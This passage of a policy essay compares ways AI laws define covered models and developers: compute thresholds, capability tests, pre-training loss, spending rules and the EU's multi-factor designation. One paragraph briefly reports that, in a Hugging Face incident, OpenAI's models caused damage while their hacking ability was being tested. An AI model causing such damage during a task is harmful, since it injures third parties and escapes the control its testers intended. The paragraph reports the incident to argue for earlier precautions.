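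Regular updates would help, but regulators may have reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. As algorithms improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of capability. The same improvements let more small developers reach that level, which is a reason to raise the threshold so that they are exempt. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. Such a rule would keep up with rising compute, but if one company trained a very large model while its competitors became more efficient, the threshold would rise when it needed to fall. Developers starting a long training run would also find it harder to predict whether the law would apply by the end.

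### Tests of capability

McCandlish argues that regulators should consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, as well as the size of training runs. Governor Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure as SB 1047.

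A capability threshold would treat an efficient model like any other, so better algorithms would not make the threshold obsolete. But a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, and researchers disagree about which tests to use. Heim and Koessler point to three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone, and the field of evaluating dangerous abilities was barely a year old when they wrote.

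In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models did the damage during a test of their hacking ability. A law that imposed security duties only after such a test would have applied too late, so some precautions have to depend on something the developer knows earlier, such as compute, the results of a weaker version of the model, or the kind of test it plans to run.

Loss is a possible compromise between compute and capability tests. Heim and Koessler rated it better than compute at tracking risk and equally hard to evade. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the loss of their models after pre-training, the main training run before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this figure, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model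 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that the measure leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Loss would reflect better algorithms and data in pre-training, which compute does not. To use loss in law, regulators would have to specify a fixed test text, keep it out of all training data, and correct for differences between tokenizers.

### Rules about the developer

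Some proposals define the company to be regulated with little or no reference to its models. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the second condition is close to the EU threshold in practice.

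Such a rule has advantages when applied to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. It covers the company whichever of its models is involved, including unreleased ones, and the company cannot escape it by training more efficiently or dividing its compute between several models. The company can also tell from its accounts whether the law applies. Many of the duties legislators care about, such as protecting model weights from theft and reporting incidents, are tasks for an organisation anyway.

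A rule based on spending can miss dangerous models that are inexpensive to build. A small laboratory could train an open-weight model further on hazardous material for a few thousand dollars, and every general compute threshold now in use would miss it too. A spending rule would also cover a large company that spent $100 million on models that sort parcels or recommend films. A law about companies therefore still needs to describe the models it is concerned with, but the description can be looser because it no longer has to separate the largest developers from everyone else.

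The Reason Foundation warns that if another five or ten states write their own definitions, developers will face a patchwork that is hard to comply with. It recommends following shared national and international standards. That would save companies work, but if the shared standard were 10^26 operations, every state's definition would miss the same models.

### Weighing many factors

Annex XIII of the AI Act takes the broadest approach, letting the European Commission consider parameters, data, compute, capabilities and users together. The Commission could therefore designate a model that it would not identify from any single number, such as a mixture of experts trained with 6 × 10^24 operations that has a trillion parameters, carefully selected data and test scores close to the best. Parameter count and data are more useful here than in a threshold because an official can ask why they are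 high or low.

A proposed Californian ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how a drafter could make a long list more precise by giving each measure of size a number. The measures include a market value above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or in AI revenue, training compute above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 employees working on AI. The list omits parameter count and training dataset size. A company must also control systems that meet a separate capability requirement, but it can check most of its position against the numbers without waiting for an official.

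Without such numbers, a list of factors offers little legal certainty. A developer planning a run of 6 × 10^24 operations in Europe knows that the presumption in Article 51 does not apply, but cannot know whether the Commission will designate the finished model. The developer might pay for evaluations and security that the law never requires, or skip them and have to add them hurriedly after release. Two similar models might also be treated differently because officials happened to examine only one. Open-ended designation would do worse than any of the single measures under California's factors, which favour early, simple and verifiable answers.

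The EU limits this uncertainty by combining designation with a fixed threshold. Most developers of the largest models can tell from compute alone how their models will be classified. The uncertainty mainly affects developers whose models were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations but may be unusually capable. The Commission could reduce it further by publishing examples of models it would and would not designate, as it already does for general-purpose models. It would then have to state how much weight it gives to a parameter count or a carefully filtered dataset, which the annex leaves open.
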